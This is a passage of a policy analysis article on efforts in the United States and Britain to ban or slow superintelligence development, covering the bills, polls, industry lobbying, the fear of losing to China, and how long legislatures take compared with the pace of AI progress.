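Political support for a ban grew before the incidents. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, published the conditional call for a ban on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues cite. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to slow, or "deliberately pace", automated AI research, though they did not ask for a ban.

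Axios describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for banning superintelligence outright. He and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. An OpenAI safety researcher endorsed it, but Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules. Some people who worry about superintelligence also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

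The incidents did lead to more scrutiny. Common Dreams reports that Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information about them from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he said executives had failed to answer most of his questions. Three further proposals were before Congress by December 4. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they require:

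- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

All of these bills would go well beyond the four laws described at the start, which suggests that some members of Congress have learned something. But any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

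In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, which would ban developing superintelligence, restrict its precursors and commit Britain to seeking an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support the bill but is considering narrower measures. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such a bill very rarely becomes law without government support.

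More than 100 British parliamentarians support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, but the statement asks only for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Labour promised such rules before winning the 2024 election. A milder AI bill in the House of Lords had its first reading in March 2025, the only stage listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *Time*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another accident to speed things up.

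Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that leaders of technology companies took their concerns to the United Nations the same month. A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations had asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Less than a month remains, and governments haven't agreed on any. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and the Security Council can't impose a binding rule over an American veto.

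### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

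These answers support a draconian law less than they seem to. The institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64 percent combines people who want a permanent prohibition with people who want proof of safety first. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which many people support for reasons unrelated to extinction. Neither question mentioned prison sentences or foreign inspectors. Both surveys predate the 2026 incidents, so they can't show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

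A newer poll from AP-NORC and the University of Chicago did find a change, but in concern about AI's effects on the environment. Cappelletti reports that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

Voters acted on similar concerns on November 3. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and the industry lost nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported that month in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

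People can organise against AI quickly when it affects their town. But a company that loses a local vote can build elsewhere, and a town that worries about its water may welcome a data centre that uses less. Sanders has tried to connect the local and national arguments. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data-centre construction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, presents the halt as a pause to protect humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares give a precedent for redirecting public anger in this way. After September 11, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks as a reason, although Iraq had little to do with them. The precedent shows that redirecting anger can work, but that it can also produce bad policy.

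### What stands in the way

AI investors have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who want light national rules in place of stricter state ones. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now endorse some government mechanism for slowing the industry. A company that supports such a general mechanism could still fight a bill that would stop its next model.

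Congress can resist industry lobbyists when they ask it to forbid AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But Congress has yet to agree on regulation of its own, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Growing investment also increases the cost of a strict law. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of public trading in November, according to the Associated Press. Part of that value depends on models the company hasn't built yet. A ban would therefore immediately cost investors money, including people who own the shares through pension funds, while nobody would see the disaster it prevented. This problem was much smaller for lawmakers in 1938, because drug companies could keep selling safe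 drugs.

The fear of losing to China is harder to answer with evidence about safety. Trump told the General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and America was far ahead and would stay there. Casar says some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

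Some officials disbelieve in the risk because they doubt that AI will become very powerful, but the Trump administration evidently doesn't share that doubt. Sobhan reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models with nuclear weapons on the day the Fable order ended. Somebody who thinks of AI as a weapon will want more of it than the enemy has. Sobel rejected this view in PoliticsHome, arguing that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. A warning shot would need to persuade governments of Sobel's claim, but one in which America's enemies used AI successfully might persuade them of the opposite.

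### How long laws take

AI has improved quickly compared with the time legislatures need to pass laws. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, if a law takes m months to pass, AI can handle tasks 2^(m/7) times as long by the time it passes. The last column applies this rate to every row, including the historical ones.

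| Measure | Period | Months | Growth in AI task length at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable order | Sent and obeyed on June 12, 2026 | Less than a day | None |
| Drug law after thalidomide | News reports in July 1962 to signature in October | 3 | 1.3-fold |
| Drug law after Elixir Sulfanilamide | Deaths in autumn 1937 to signature in June 1938 | 8 | 2.2-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025, takes effect January 2027 | 22 | 9-fold |
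| California's AI safety law | SB 1047 introduced February 2024, SB 53 in force January 2026 | 23 | 10-fold |
| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021, enforcement powers over general-purpose models August 2026 | 63 | About 500-fold |

The drug laws look faster partly because their time is measured from the disaster to the signing, which leaves out years of earlier debate. Software tasks are also an imperfect measure of danger. Still, the European case shows how much can change before a law applies. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, and legislators added rules for them after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The legislators learned while writing the law, but companies released several generations of models before anyone could enforce it.

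Speed would matter a great deal if Christiano is right. His estimate of a 50 percent risk of AI takeover over three years of the fastest possible development implies a risk of about 6 percent during a three-month wait, and about 35 percent during the 22 months New York needed. If the risk is spread over several decades, a two-year delay is much less dangerous. Supporters of a strict law therefore have to persuade legislators both that the danger is real and that it is near.

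IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who say they expect AI to be able to do all of their companies' research by 2028. If Congress took up a bill in January 2027 and it moved as fast as New York's, it would take effect in November 2028. A dramatic accident could speed up the vote, but regulators would still need tested monitoring devices, and Scher and colleagues expect good security features inside chips to take years.

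IFP fears that a frightened public will demand "ill-thought-out or even draconian" measures, such as a ban on data centres. It would prefer officials to specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and, if companies cross that line, to move computing and staff to safer work. Its other recommendations would also be useful to supporters of a ban. They include building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify and using the talks with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement. IFP also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it went public.
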